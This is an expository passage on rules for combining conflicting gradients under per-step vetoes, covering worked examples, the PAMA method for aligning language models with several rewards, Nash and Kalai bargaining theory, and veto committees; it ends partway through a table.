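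Each step of DualProj's slide ends slightly outside the circle, like the earlier tangent step (3, −1), so a loop that checked the actual utilities would reject it. Over the whole slide, f1 would rise by about 0.2 with steps of length 0.1 and by about 0.02 with steps of length 0.01. In this example, the other three rules give both candidates a positive gain everywhere off the segment, so short enough steps pass even strict approval.

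Quinton and Rey plotted the paths that these four rules and others took from several starting points on small problems with two quadratic losses. On one problem with conflicting gradients, the plain average and several other rules raised one of the losses along the way, but these four never raised either.

### Equal treatment has several meanings

Chen and colleagues note that some applications need only one Pareto-optimal solution, and that researchers then usually treat all the objectives as equally important. Each of the four rules treats the objectives equally in a different sense. In the two-target example, the minimum-norm rule lowers both losses by the same amount, while the Nash rule does this for the distances. Once the gradients conflict, UPGrad lowers both losses by the same percentage. DualProj averages the gradients with equal weight, then changes the average only as much as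 needed to avoid a veto.

Starting from the mirror-image point (8, 6) confirms that no rule has a built-in favorite, since every endpoint is mirrored too:

| Start | Minimum norm | Nash | UPGrad | DualProj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2.00 | 2.09 | 2.17 | 2.24 |
| (2, 6) | 2.00 | 3.16 | 3.82 | 4.47 |
| (2, 12) | 2.00 | 3.87 | 4.38 | 4.85 |
| (8, 6) | 8.00 | 6.84 | 6.18 | 5.53 |

The minimum-norm rule keeps the gap between the two losses constant, while the other three rules narrow it. From a start directly above the midpoint, where the two losses are equal, all four rules lead straight down to t = 5.

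The rules differ most when the optimizer starts far from the segment. As the starting point moves higher above (2, 0), the minimum-norm rule still ends at t = 2, while the endpoints of the other three approach 5. From (2, 1), the choice of rule hardly changes the endpoint, but it still affects which candidate benefits. DualProj ends at the edge of the reachable range, where candidate 1's loss is still at its starting value of 5 and only candidate 2's loss has fallen.

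A designer can also give up equal treatment without giving up the veto. *Nash Gradient Aggregation as Risk Budgeting* (2026) studies a version of the Nash rule in which each candidate has a budget b and the optimizer maximizes

b1 log(d · g1) + ... + bm log(d · gm).

Setting every budget to 1 gives the ordinary rule. In the two-target example, raising candidate 2's budget turns each step toward b. If that budget is overwhelmingly larger, the optimizer goes almost straight toward b until it is 6 away from a, then follows the circle of radius 6 around a to about t = 6. With the budgets reversed, it ends near t = 0.51. Intermediate budgets give every endpoint in between, so the Nash rule can reach most of the possible endpoints, which run from t = 0 to t = 6.32. Quinton and Rey point out that UPGrad accepts weights in the same way and still avoids conflict.

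The minimum-norm rule can be slow when one gradient is much longer than another, so some versions divide each gradient by its length first. This can also change the endpoint. With two gradients of length 1, the shortest vector in the hull lies along their bisector, which is the Nash direction, so the endpoint in the two-target example would move from t = 2 to t = 3.16. In *Multiobjective Balanced Gradient Flow*, Yin (2025) studies a family of such methods in the limit of very small steps and proves that, for convex losses and under some further conditions, the path converges to a weakly Pareto-optimal point. The theorem does not identify which one.

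### Mixed rules and random proposals

If the optimizer switches between rules partway through, the order of the rules affects where it stops. Suppose it starts at (2, 6), uses one rule until its height above the segment is 3, and then uses another. It stops at t = 2.53 if the minimum-norm rule comes first and the Nash rule second, and at t = 2.81 if the order is reversed.

An acceptance loop with random proposals has no fixed endpoint. Suppose the first proposal from (2, 6) is (1, 1), where the losses are 2 and 82. Both candidates approve, and the endpoint must then lie between t = 0.94 and t = 1.41. If the first proposal is (5, 2) instead, both losses are 29, both candidates approve again, and the endpoint must lie between t = 4.61 and t = 5.39. Rerunning the loop with new random numbers could therefore change which candidate comes out ahead, even though the log of every run would record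 unanimous approval at each step.

### Differences between trained networks

In the two-target example, every endpoint is on the Pareto front, so choosing between rules always means trading one candidate's utility for another's. With neural networks, whose losses are not convex, one rule's endpoint can be worse than another's for every candidate.

Hu and colleagues compared the rules on Adult, a dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained a small network with three losses. The first measured prediction error. The other two were smoothed measures of unfairness between two groups, such as men and women. One was the gap in how often the network correctly identifies high earners, and the other was the gap in how often it wrongly labels other people as high earners. The results are averages over four runs, and all figures are percentages or percentage points:

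| Rule | Accuracy | Gap among high earners | Gap among others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum norm | 75.70 | 61.04 | 7.56 |
| Nash, rescaled | 76.19 | 58.96 | 7.08 |
| UPGrad | 77.66 | 62.36 | 6.97 |
| DualProj | 79.02 | 53.97 | 6.20 |

DualProj did better than the other three rules on every measure, so anyone who cares about accuracy and small gaps should prefer its result, whatever weight they give to each. The difference reflects the quality of the search.

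UPGrad was about 2 points more accurate than minimum norm and had a smaller gap among people who are not high earners, but its gap among high earners was 1.3 points larger. Someone has to decide whether the extra accuracy is worth the extra unfairness among high earners. Choosing between UPGrad and the rescaled Nash rule involves a similar trade-off.

Step length also mattered. When Hu and colleagues rescaled UPGrad's steps to lie in the convex hull of the gradients, accuracy fell to 76.75% and the gaps became 60.18 and 7.37. This change in length alone turned a trade-off between UPGrad and the minimum-norm rule into a lead for UPGrad on all three measures, although some of the differences were close to the variation between runs.

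The comparison excluded the original Nash rule because it was unstable. Its standard implementation gives every step the same length, even close to a stationary point, so the optimizer keeps overshooting. Alternating between the rules gave results within or close to the range of the individual rules. For example, choosing a rule at random at each step reached 76.42% accuracy with gaps of 60.90 and 7.45.

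The veto applied to the smoothed losses during training, but the table reports accuracy and the unsmoothed gaps, so a step could pass the veto without improving the measures those losses approximate. One dataset and four runs are enough to show that the step rule matters, but not that DualProj is generally best.

The rules ranked differently in Quinton and Rey's image tests. The Nash rule reached 31.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly below even the minimum-norm rule. DualProj and UPGrad had similar accuracy on all six image datasets.

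### When one candidate opposes another

The choice of rule becomes especially important when two candidates almost completely disagree. Hu and colleagues tested this in federated learning, where several clients train a shared network on their own data and send in gradients. Ten clients each had 2,000 images from CIFAR-10, with some categories missing. In every round, an attacker picked one client at random and submitted the reverse of its gradient with a little noise added. These are the average accuracies after 1,000 rounds, using the rescaled version of each rule:

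| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attacker (baseline) | 54.1% |
| Minimum norm | 21.1% |
| Nash | 43.3% |
| UPGrad | 51.1% |
| DualProj | 51.5% |

The minimum-norm rule gives the client's gradient and the attacker's reversed copy weights of nearly one half each. The two almost cancel, so the step is tiny and the network learns little. The projection rules remove movement along the disputed direction, but they can still use directions that neither side opposes, which are plentiful in a network with many parameters.

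For a designer with uncertain utilities, the attacker's gradient corresponds to that of a candidate utility almost opposite to a sensible one. Including such a candidate by mistake could nearly stop progress under the minimum-norm rule, well before the unanimity constraint required it to stop. The same mistake would have slowed progress much less under UPGrad or DualProj in this experiment.

Hu and colleagues' own remedy is to cap the weight that the minimum-norm rule can give any gradient. Accuracy rose to 51.5% with a cap of 0.1, but with about ten gradients, a cap that low makes the step nearly a plain average. They confirmed by measurement that the capped rule sometimes moves against a gradient, so it gains robustness by giving up the veto. DualProj reached the same accuracy while keeping the veto.

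### PAMA and language models with several rewards

Developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes a response, a reward model trained on human preferences scores it, and training makes responses with high scores more likely. A developer who uses several reward models, such as one for harmlessness and one for humor, has to combine their scores. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) proposes PAMA, which adapts the minimum-norm rule to this setting.

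The ordinary rule takes too much computation for a large model because it computes and compares a gradient for every reward. By He and Maghsudi's estimate, comparing ten gradients in a model with ten billion parameters takes about 10¹² operations. PAMA reduces this to about ten operations by working with advantages. A response's advantage is the amount by which its reward exceeds the reward predicted during training.

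For a single response, each reward's gradient is its advantage multiplied by a vector shared by all the rewards. The shortest weighted average of the gradients therefore uses the weights that bring the average advantage closest to zero. PAMA first replaces every negative advantage with zero. The weighted average closest to zero is then the smallest of the resulting advantages, and PAMA uses that number to update the model.

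For example, a response with advantages of 2.0 for harmlessness and 0.3 for length counts as 0.3, while one with 0.8 for both counts as 0.8. A response with advantages of 5.0 and −0.1 counts as zero. The rule therefore promotes a response only if all of its advantages are positive. Making such a response more likely and all the others proportionally less likely raises every average reward. In practice, responses share the model's parameters, so promoting one can also change the rewards of others.

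He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto stationary point, but their description of that point fits only a Pareto-optimal one. In their proof, once the negative advantages are removed, every reward's gradient is a nonnegative multiple of one shared vector. Unless that vector is zero, the gradients can cancel only if at least one reward's advantage is zero. Training can then stop while the other rewards still have room to improve, just as it can under the ordinary minimum-norm rule when one candidate is satisfied.

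Removing negative advantages can also make a reward look satisfied when it is not. Suppose a model chooses with equal probability among three responses to a prompt:

| Response | Harmlessness | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Short and safe | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Long and risky | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Middling | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The average is 0.47 for each reward, and no response is above average on both. Applied to each response separately, PAMA therefore makes none of them more likely, and the model doesn't change. But if the model stopped giving the middling response and split its choices evenly between the other two, both averages would rise to 0.5. PAMA misses this improvement because it discards the negative advantages, which would have made the middling response less likely.

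The experiments compare PAMA with a fixed weighted sum of the rewards and with MGDA-UB, a cheaper approximation of the minimum-norm rule. He and Maghsudi first trained GPT-2, a small model with 125 million parameters, to write film reviews that were both positive and long. They then trained LLaMA-2, which has 7 billion parameters, to give harmless and long answers. A higher score is better throughout:

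| Model and reward | MGDA-UB | Weighted sum | PAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2: positive sentiment | 1.47 | 1.62 | 2.32 |
| GPT-2: length | 1.19 | 1.23 | 1.42 |
| LLaMA-2: harmlessness | −0.28 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| LLaMA-2: length | 9.08 | 5.35 | 3.14 |

On GPT-2, PAMA did better on both rewards, so there was no trade-off to judge. Of the three methods tested on LLaMA-2, PAMA gave the most harmless answers and the shortest ones, and the least harmless method gave the longest. He and Maghsudi call PAMA's result a favorable trade-off. Most people would probably agree, since harmlessness matters more than length, but that judgment is not part of the method. If the second reward had been helpfulness instead of length, a similar shift could have been much harder to judge. The LLaMA-2 results also come from a single run, so another run might have ended with a different balance.

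Many other balances between the two rewards would have satisfied the convergence theorem equally well. *FERERO* (2024) notes that convergence to Pareto stationarity alone does not make clear what theoretical advantage the minimum-norm rule and its variants have over a fixed weighted sum. A weighted sum at least requires the developer to write the weights down, as does the method in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*. PAMA computes its own weights for each response, so the final balance depends on the starting model, the scales of the rewards and the responses that the model happens to generate during training.

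## Units, coordinates and bargaining theory

The scale of a utility is often a convention. A candidate that counts minutes of power outage ranks outcomes the same way as one that counts hours. Multiplying a utility by a positive number does not change whether a move raises or lowers it, so the candidate approves the same moves. Jiang proved that the Pareto stationary points also stay the same, because different weights can offset the rescaling. At (2, 0) in the two-target example, the gradients cancel with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If candidate 1's utility is multiplied by four, they cancel with equal weights.

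The endpoint can still move. Khosrowshahli, Park and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploring the Potential of Multi-objective Optimization for Single-task Model Learning* that positive scaling can change the path a training method takes.

### Multiplying one utility by four

Suppose the optimizer starts at (2, 6) as before, but candidate 1's loss is now 4f1. The table gives the endpoint under each step rule, with candidate 1's final loss converted back to the original units:

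| Rule | Endpoint t before | Endpoint t after | Final f1 before | Final f1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum norm | 2.00 | 4.69 | 4.0 | 22.0 |
| Nash | 3.16 | 3.16 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| UPGrad | 3.82 | 2.37 | 14.6 | 5.6 |
| DualProj | 4.47 | 2.00 | 20.0 | 4.0 |

The change of units reverses the order of the rules. Minimum norm was the best rule for candidate 1 and is now the worst.

The minimum-norm rule gives both candidates equal gains, so 4f1 − f2 now stays at 160 − 100 = 60. On the segment this means 4t² − (10 − t)² = 60, which gives t = 4.69. Both losses fall by about 72 in the new units, but for candidate 1 that is only 18 in the old units. A candidate whose loss is measured in larger numbers therefore gains less under this rule. DualProj has the opposite bias, because larger numbers give a candidate more influence over the average gradient. Descent along that average now goes straight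 down from (2, 6) to t = 2. UPGrad also averages, so it moves the same way.

Under the Nash rule, multiplying one gain by 4 multiplies every possible product of the gains by 4, so the same direction still wins.

Extreme enough units can make the minimum-norm rule stop almost anywhere between t = 0.51 and t = 6. A designer can move the Nash rule's stopping point across the same range by varying its budgets. The designer sets priorities explicitly when choosing budgets, but may inherit the units from whoever wrote the utility.

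Scaling matters in practice too. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SIMS*, tested methods that combine several training losses into one number on a two-task problem with a known Pareto front. They multiplied the two losses by 10 and 1, then by 1 and 10. Equal weighting and two more elaborate methods drifted toward whichever task had the larger loss values, and one of them sometimes failed to converge. A method based on the product of the losses was unaffected by the scaling but stopped away from the front.

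In their own method, Chen, Liu and colleagues score a network by how much some other setting of its parameters could improve every task at once, measuring improvement as the fall in ψ(loss), where ψ is an increasing function. They prove that the score can be independent of units only if ψ is a logarithm, up to constants. Since ln(4f) = ln 4 + ln f, a change of units adds the same constant to the log loss before and after any move, and the constant cancels.

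Taking logarithms also makes the minimum-norm rule independent of units. In the two-target example, the rule then keeps f1/f2 constant and ends at t = 3.87, with or without the factor of 4. But the result now depends on the zero point of each loss. Adding 100 to candidate 2's loss changes neither its preferences nor its gradient, so all four ordinary rules give the same result as before. The same addition moves the logarithmic version's endpoint from t = 3.87 to t = 5.

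Another common remedy is to normalize the gradients before combining them. Khosrowshahli and colleagues compared such methods with a fixed weighted sum on several tasks. For one image-generating network, a normalized minimum-norm rule reduced the standard measure of distance between generated and real images from 79.0 to 46.6 (lower is better). The benefits depended strongly on the normalization, how the researchers split the loss into objectives, and the rule for combining gradients. UPGrad improved a network with five objectives but worsened a related one with three.

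### Measuring the distance between actions

The Nash rule doesn't require comparable utilities, but it does require a way to compare the lengths of steps, because Hu and colleagues' formula penalizes length. A step's length depends on how we describe the actions, while the gains don't, because they are changes in utility. In a labor negotiation over hourly pay and vacation, for example, somebody has to decide whether a change of one dollar is a longer step than a change of one day.

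In the two-target example, the candidates disagree about horizontal position, while both gain from a move down toward the segment. Vo and Padgham (2007), in *Searching for Joint Gains in Automated Negotiations*, list issues without direct conflict as one source of joint improvement, and vertical position is such an issue here. If vertical distance counts for less, the optimizer can buy more of this agreed improvement with each step. These are the approximate endpoints of the Nash rule from (2, 6), with very small steps:

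| Weight of vertical distance relative to horizontal | Endpoint t |
|---|---|
| Very large | 3.7 |
| 1 | 3.16 |
| 1/2 | 2.7 |
| 1/10 | 2.1 |
| Close to zero | 2.0 |

When vertical moves carry a very small penalty, the optimizer drops almost straight down to the segment. The two candidates' preferences and the units are unchanged.

With two candidate utilities, the Nash rule picks a step that raises each by the same fraction of the most that any step of that length could raise it. Step length therefore provides the common scale that the utilities lack, and measuring length differently changes how the rule trades one utility's gain against the other's.

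The minimum-norm rule still ends at t = 2 for every weight in the table, because it keeps f1 − f2 constant along any route and only one point on the segment has that difference. In general, though, the endpoint can depend on the weight. With candidate 1's utility multiplied by 4, halving the weight of vertical distance moves the endpoint from 4.69 to about 3.9. In the first part of that path, the shortest vector in the hull is candidate 2's gradient, and following it gives candidate 1 the larger gain in the rescaled units.

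Many training programs change the measure of distance without the designer intending it, because adaptive optimizers rescale each coordinate of a step according to its recent gradients. Khosrowshahli and colleagues point out that UPGrad's guarantee against conflict applies to the direction before this rescaling. At (4, 2), DualProj's step points along (2, −4), which leaves candidate 1's utility unchanged to first order. If the optimizer then halves the second coordinate, the step points along (2, −2) and candidate 1's utility falls.

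Human negotiators face the same choice of direction. *Searching for Joint Gains in Multi-Party Negotiations* (Ehtamo, Kettunen and Hämäläinen, 2001) presents a tool that a mediator can use to find directions that benefit every party, one step at a time, until they reach a Pareto-optimal agreement. The parties answer fairly simple questions about their preferences and don't have to reveal their full utility functions. Ehtamo and Hämäläinen (2001) discuss this method alongside another in which the mediator proposes constraints to the parties.

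A mediator who knows only the direction in which each of two parties would most like to move can choose the direction halfway between them. This is the Nash direction for two parties. It doesn't depend on how strongly either party feels, so neither gains by exaggerating the size of its utility. It still has the Nash rule's weakness, because each party's preferred direction depends on how the mediator measures pay against vacation.

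### Nash's solution to a single bargain

The step rule is named after Nash, who asked in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) where two rational people should end up if they can cooperate in several ways. Each person has a utility function that also ranks gambles, and its zero and unit are arbitrary. Nash sets the zero at the outcome without cooperation and leaves the unit free, so independence of units is part of the set-up rather than one of the numbered assumptions. Because the two people can agree to a gamble between bargains, the set of available utility pairs is convex.

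Nash then makes three assumptions about the solution:

- **No waste.** The two never choose an outcome if another one is better for both.
- **Irrelevant options.** If the solution of a larger set is still available in a smaller set inside it, it is the solution of the smaller set too.
- **Symmetry.** If suitable units make the set symmetric between the two people, they gain equally in those units.

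Only the outcome that maximizes the product of the two gains satisfies all of these assumptions. To prove it, Nash chooses units in which that outcome is (1, 1). No available pair of gains can then add up to more than 2. If one did, the line from (1, 1) toward it would contain available points with a product above 1. The available set therefore fits inside a square that is symmetric between the two people and has one side along the line where the gains add up to 2. If everything in the square were available, the solution would have to be (1, 1), by symmetry and the absence of waste. Since (1, 1) is also in the original set, the second assumption makes it the solution there too.

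In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions. Under Nash's solution, which maximizes the product of their gains, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. If Bill also gave Jack a box, the gains would be 8 and 6, a product of 48. A rule that maximizes the smaller gain would select the deal with the box. But if Jack's utilities were all three times as large, the gains would be 12 and 15 without the box and 8 and 18 with it, and that rule would select the deal without the box. Nash's solution is the same in both cases.

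The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* quotes and questions a textbook's statement that such a solution involves no comparison between people's utilities. Nash's proof gives some reason to doubt the statement. In the units that put the solution at (1, 1), the two people gain equally and the sum of their gains is as large as possible. The solution therefore treats 12 of Bill's units as worth 5 of Jack's. The available bargains determine this exchange rate, so nobody has to supply it.

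A designer could apply Nash's solution to the two-target example just once, using the starting point as the fallback, meaning the outcome without cooperation. Maximizing (40 − f1) × (100 − f2) gives t = 3.38. This answer doesn't depend on the units of the utilities or on how anyone measures the plane, because only the available utilities enter the calculation. The step-by-step Nash rule ends at t = 3.16 because the point reached by each step becomes the fallback for the next.

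### Dividing a bargain into stages

Suppose two parties can share any gains x and y that add up to at most 12. Nash's solution gives them 6 each. Suppose instead that they first settle a smaller problem, in which x + 2y can be at most 8, and then bargain over the rest with that agreement as their starting point. The first stage gives them 4 and 2. That leaves 6 units to divide equally, so they finish with 7 and 5.

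Equal gains would avoid this difference. The parties would get 2.67 each in the first stage and 6 each at the end, as they would without stages. But the result depends on the units. If the second party's utility numbers are all doubled, equal gains would give each party 8 in the new units, which is 8 and 4 in the old ones. Nash's solution would still give 6 and 6 in the old units.

Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, identified the solutions that do not depend on the stages. These are the proportional solutions, which fix a ratio between the parties' gains and go as far as possible in that ratio. Equal gains is the ratio 1:1. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions*, restates Kalai's axioms and proves related results, from which one version of the theorem follows. It needs four conditions:

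1. Solving a smaller set first, and then the larger set from that point, gives the same result as solving the larger set at once.
2. Everybody gains whenever a gain for everybody is possible.
3. Adding a constant to someone's utility only adds that constant to their result.
4. A slight change in the available set changes the result only slightly.

The available sets also have to allow free disposal, meaning that the parties can always settle for less.

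In the simplest sets, the gains may add up to at most r. The solution must use all of r. Otherwise the parties could treat the result as a first stage, and by condition 2 a second stage over the same set would give everybody more, which contradicts condition 1. If r doubles, the parties can solve the original set first, and what remains is an exact copy of it. By condition 3 they divide the copy in the same way, so everyone's gain doubles. Repeating this argument, and filling in the values between, shows that the solutions for all values of r lie on one ray from the starting point, with direction p.

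The ray leaves any other set at some point, called the exit point here. For any q on the ray just before the exit point, the box of outcomes in which nobody gets more than at q has q as its solution. If the solution were anything else, somebody would already be at their maximum in the box, and a second stage over the simple set whose solution is q would have to raise them above q, which is a contradiction. The parties can therefore solve the box first and then the full set, which leaves everyone with at least as much as at q. Since q can be arbitrarily close to the exit point, the solution gives everyone at least as much as the exit point does. If nobody can get more than that without someone else getting less, the solution is the exit point. Condition 4 extends the result to the remaining sets.

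The direction p compares the parties' utilities by setting how many units of one party's utility go with one unit of another's, so changing one party's units without changing p selects a different outcome. In another 2012 paper, *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Rachmilevitch describes bargaining theory as split over this comparison. Nash's solution treats utilities as numbers without concrete meaning, while equal gains treats them as something like willingness to pay. The two views agree when there is a common unit. Nash shows that if both parties' utility is proportional to money, they get the same money profit.

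Kalai also derived the proportional solutions without referring to stages. As restated in *Proportional Bargaining Solutions, Strictly Comprehensive Sets and the Axiom of Continuity* (Carvalho, 2021), the theorem includes an axiom requiring the result to scale when everyone's utility is multiplied by the same number. Nash's set-up is much more demanding because it allows each person's units to change separately.

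Proportional solutions also never leave anyone worse off when new options are added, which suits an optimizer with vetoes. Nash's solution lacks this property. Suppose two parties can gain at most 10 and 6, and can reach both maximums at once, so Nash's solution gives them those amounts. If an outcome worth 0 and 20 also becomes available, along with gambles between it and the old ones, the solution moves to 7.1 and 10. An optimizer already at 10 and 6 could not make that move, because the first candidate would veto the drop from 10 to 7.1.

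In the two-target example, the minimum-norm rule reaches the equal-gains solution, where each candidate gains 36. Stopping at any intermediate point with equal gains and restarting from there would not change the endpoint. If candidate 1's utility is multiplied by 4, the rule reaches a different proportional solution, where candidate 2 gains four times as much as candidate 1 in the original units.

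### Equal gains on other scales

*Two-Person Bargaining Problems and Comparable Utility* (Myerson, 1977) reaches a more general conclusion than Kalai's article. It also imposes a condition on sequences of bargains, together with three others. These conditions allow utilities to be stretched unevenly, as long as the order of outcomes stays the same. The solution must then equalize the two players' gains on some such stretched scale.

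Myerson's theorem is about choosing outcomes, not steps, but three of the step rules follow the same pattern in the two-target example. Minimum norm equalizes gains in squared distance, Nash equalizes gains in distance, and UPGrad, once the gradients conflict, equalizes gains in the logarithm of squared distance. For a given candidate, all three scales rank the points in the same order, so the rules differ in which scale they treat as comparable between candidates.

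*Bargaining with an agenda* (O'Neill, Samet and colleagues, 2004) presents a model in which the outcome doesn't depend on the scale of the utilities, but does depend on the order in which issues come up. The set of available outcomes grows as new issues arise, and the parties bargain again after each small expansion, with their last agreement as the fallback. As the expansions become very small, Nash's solution leads to a definite path, and so do many other solutions.

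To describe the path, let f(u) be the time at which a combination of utilities u first becomes available. The partial derivative of f with respect to party i's utility is the extra time needed to make one more unit available to that party. With n parties, party i's utility rises at the rate

1 / (n × that derivative).

Each party therefore receives an equal share of the newly available time, converted into utility at the current rate. Stretching a party's utility scale, even unevenly, changes the conversion rate to match, so the path goes through the same outcomes.

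The agenda is still a choice. O'Neill and colleagues assume that restarting from an earlier agreement leads along the same path if the agenda stays the same. Kalai's condition is much stronger, since it requires the same result for every choice of first stage. For an optimizer, the measure of step length works much like an agenda, because it determines which combinations of utilities the optimizer can reach first.

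No rule can be independent of both the units and the stages if everyone has to gain and the other conditions of Kalai's theorem hold. Such a rule would have to follow a fixed ray that stays the same when one party's units are doubled. Only a ray along one of the axes does, and it gives one party the whole gain. From (2, 6), a rule that gave the whole gain to candidate 2 would end at t = 6.32 in any units. A rule that never moves is also independent of both units and stages, so a rule with both kinds of independence has to give up either impartiality or progress.

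### Neutral families of procedures

Champsaur (1976), in *Neutrality of planning procedures in an economy with public goods*, used "neutral" in a different sense, to describe families of procedures. Laffont and Maskin define a family as neutral if, for every point in the reachable range, some member of the family can reach it. The MDP processes described earlier are neutral in this sense. Sato (2015), in *The MDP Procedure for Public Goods and Local Strategy Proofness*, writes that the planner can guide the outcome through the shares of the surplus but cannot fix the final allocation in advance.

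Reaching the ends of the range means giving one participant the entire surplus, as in the example with apples and loaves. Sato notes that Drèze and de la Vallée Poussin gave every participant a positive share, while Champsaur allowed shares of zero.

By this standard, the Nash rule with adjustable budgets is close to neutral in the two-target example, but it misses the ends of the reachable range. Even a step straight toward candidate 2's target lowers candidate 1's loss at first, and the veto then blocks any step that would raise that loss again. An MDP process avoids this by taking compensation from anyone who would otherwise gain more than their share.

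Neutrality can conflict with honesty when people report their own preferences. Sato explains that if the planner wants truthful reports to be each person's best choice at every moment, whatever the others report, the only option within the MDP family is to divide the surplus equally. That leaves a single procedure, and the planner has no influence over where it ends. With only two people, Laffont and Maskin recover neutrality outside the MDP family by varying how strongly the supply of the public good responds to the reports. They obtain a neutral family of procedures in which honesty is still the best choice. A designer who writes the candidate utilities as functions need not worry about false reports, but would if rival groups supplied the candidates.

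A family that is neutral in Champsaur's sense favors no eligible endpoint because whoever sets the parameters selects the endpoint. With Nash's solution, that person can't change the result by changing the units, but the exchange rate between utilities depends on the available options, and the result can depend on how the bargaining is divided into stages. Kalai's solution gives the same result however the stages are divided, but someone must supply the exchange rate.

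## Approving each step, the final result or the whole plan

The rule used so far is stepwise approval, which compares each proposed point with the current one under every candidate utility. A designer could instead use final approval, which compares only the end of the run with its start, so the optimizer can take any route between them. A third option is advance approval, which compares whole policies before any chance event has happened. The comparison uses each candidate's expected utility, which is its average over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

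### Checking only the end of the run

In the two-target example, an optimizer that follows the average gradient from (2, 6) heads for (5, 0). Under stepwise approval it stops at (4, 2), because going further would raise candidate 1's loss, f1. Under final approval it continues to (5, 0). On this last stretch f1 rises from 20 to 25 and f2 falls from 40 to 25. Both losses are still below their starting values of 40 and 100, so both candidates approve the result.

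Stepwise approval raises the utility floors with every accepted move, but final approval leaves them at their starting values, so any t from 0 to 6.32 can still pass at the end. The optimizer can also pass through bad states on the way, such as the disastrous strip between the targets in the earlier example, and both candidates will approve an endpoint of (6, 0) on the far side. In a live system, though, crossing that strip would cause a real disaster.

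A single check at the end can also waste a whole run. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7 on the two candidates, the optimizer goes from (2, 6) to (7, 0), where f1 is 49. Candidate 1 rejects the result, so the optimizer returns to (2, 6). A designer who had saved the points along the way could use the last one that passes, near (6.26, 0.89), where the losses are just under 40 and about 14.8.

The number of checks therefore affects the endpoint. A single check at the end lets the average-gradient run reach (5, 0). An extra check at (4, 2) would reset the loss limits to 20 and 40, and candidate 1 would then refuse the rest of the run.

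Letting each party veto each step can block gains even when nobody has to end up worse off. Soares gives an example with two traders in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. One deal would take 1 pepper from Alice and give Bob 2 mushrooms. Another would give Alice 3 peppers and take 2 mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first deal and Bob vetoes the second. If they accepted both, Alice would gain 2 peppers and Bob would lose nothing. Alice could then give Bob one of the peppers, leaving both better off.

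### A committee that keeps the pizza it has

John Wentworth, who also raised the snake-bounty objection to early stopping, once defended stepwise vetoes as a model of how agents behave. The essay was *Why Subagents?* (2019). Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, restate its argument before rejecting it. Their version has two people, David and John, who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. These are their utilities:

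| Person | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The committee refuses to switch from mushroom to anchovy, because John would lose, and refuses to switch back, because David would lose. No single utility function over toppings describes this behavior. If refusing both switches meant a tie, mushroom and anchovy would have the same utility, and so would anchovy and pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would then tie too, although both people prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

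Such preferences are incomplete, since the committee ranks some pairs of toppings but not others. But nobody can exploit the committee by charging a small fee for each swap and leading it back to the topping it started with. Every swap it accepts raises both utilities, so it never returns to a topping it has given up. Wentworth's 2019 essay concluded that any system that resists this kind of exploitation can be modeled as a committee of utility maximizers with vetoes, even if the system doesn't maximize a single utility.

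The committee's choices depend on its history. Suppose it starts with cheese and receives one offer each of mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy. If anchovy comes first, the committee accepts it and refuses the other two. If mushroom or pepperoni comes first, it ends with pepperoni. Like a step rule, the order of offers selects one of several outcomes that the vetoes would allow. The order matters less when there is an option that everyone likes best, such as sausage, because the committee accepts it whenever it is offered and then keeps it.

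In the two-target example, whoever makes the first offer can choose the endpoint. From (2, 6), both candidates would accept either (6.3, 0) or (0.1, 0), and once they had accepted one, no later offer could pass.

*No Way Out* (2025), an economics paper on committees, calls a policy-making environment agenda-independent if changing the agenda cannot alter the path of policy choices. The pizza committee is not agenda-independent. However, the paper also proves that the known conditions for agenda-independence leave a committee open to special interests, since a group can get its favored policy chosen more often by influencing as little as one decision.

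Markets similarly depend on their history, because past trades affect who owns what. In Soares's dialogue, a market consists of Alice, who cares more about peppers, and Bob, who cares more about mushrooms. Someone offers the market 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. The market accepts if Alice owns nearly everything and refuses if Bob does. Its internal price is 3 peppers per mushroom in both cases, so the price alone isn't enough to predict the answer.

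People also tend to keep what they have. *Choices without preferences* (2025) analyzes this habit as a rational way to choose with incomplete preferences, although psychologists know it as an anomaly.

### Agreeing before the offers arrive

Soares persuaded Wentworth that a committee like this does pass up gains. Suppose David and John are equally likely to have mushroom or anchovy when one last offer arrives. They are offered anchovy if they have mushroom, and pepperoni if they have anchovy. If either can veto a change, they keep what they have, so David's average utility is 2 and John's is 1.5. Wentworth and Lorell propose a contract for such cases. John promises not to veto the change from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises the same for the change from anchovy to pepperoni. They then end up with anchovy or pepperoni, which raises David's average to 2.5 and John's to 2.

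The contract's terms have to match the probability of each offer. If the anchovy offer came only half the time, David would give up anchovy more often than receive it, and would gain nothing on average. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing the contract. If a coin toss decides whether David has to waive the veto, the chance of ending with anchovy stays at one half. The contract then only shifts probability from mushroom to pepperoni, which both people prefer, and each gains 0.25 on average.

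The gain can be larger. In the next example, the pairs are utilities (u1, u2), not points in the plane. The optimizer starts at (0, 0), and a fair coin flip determines whether it is offered (3, 1) or (1, 3). Both candidates approve either offer. The next offer is (2, 6) if the optimizer has (3, 1), and (6, 2) if it has (1, 3). Accepting it would lower one candidate's utility by 1 and raise the other's by 5.

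| Rule | Result after (3, 1) | Result after (1, 3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise vetoes | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | (2, 2) |
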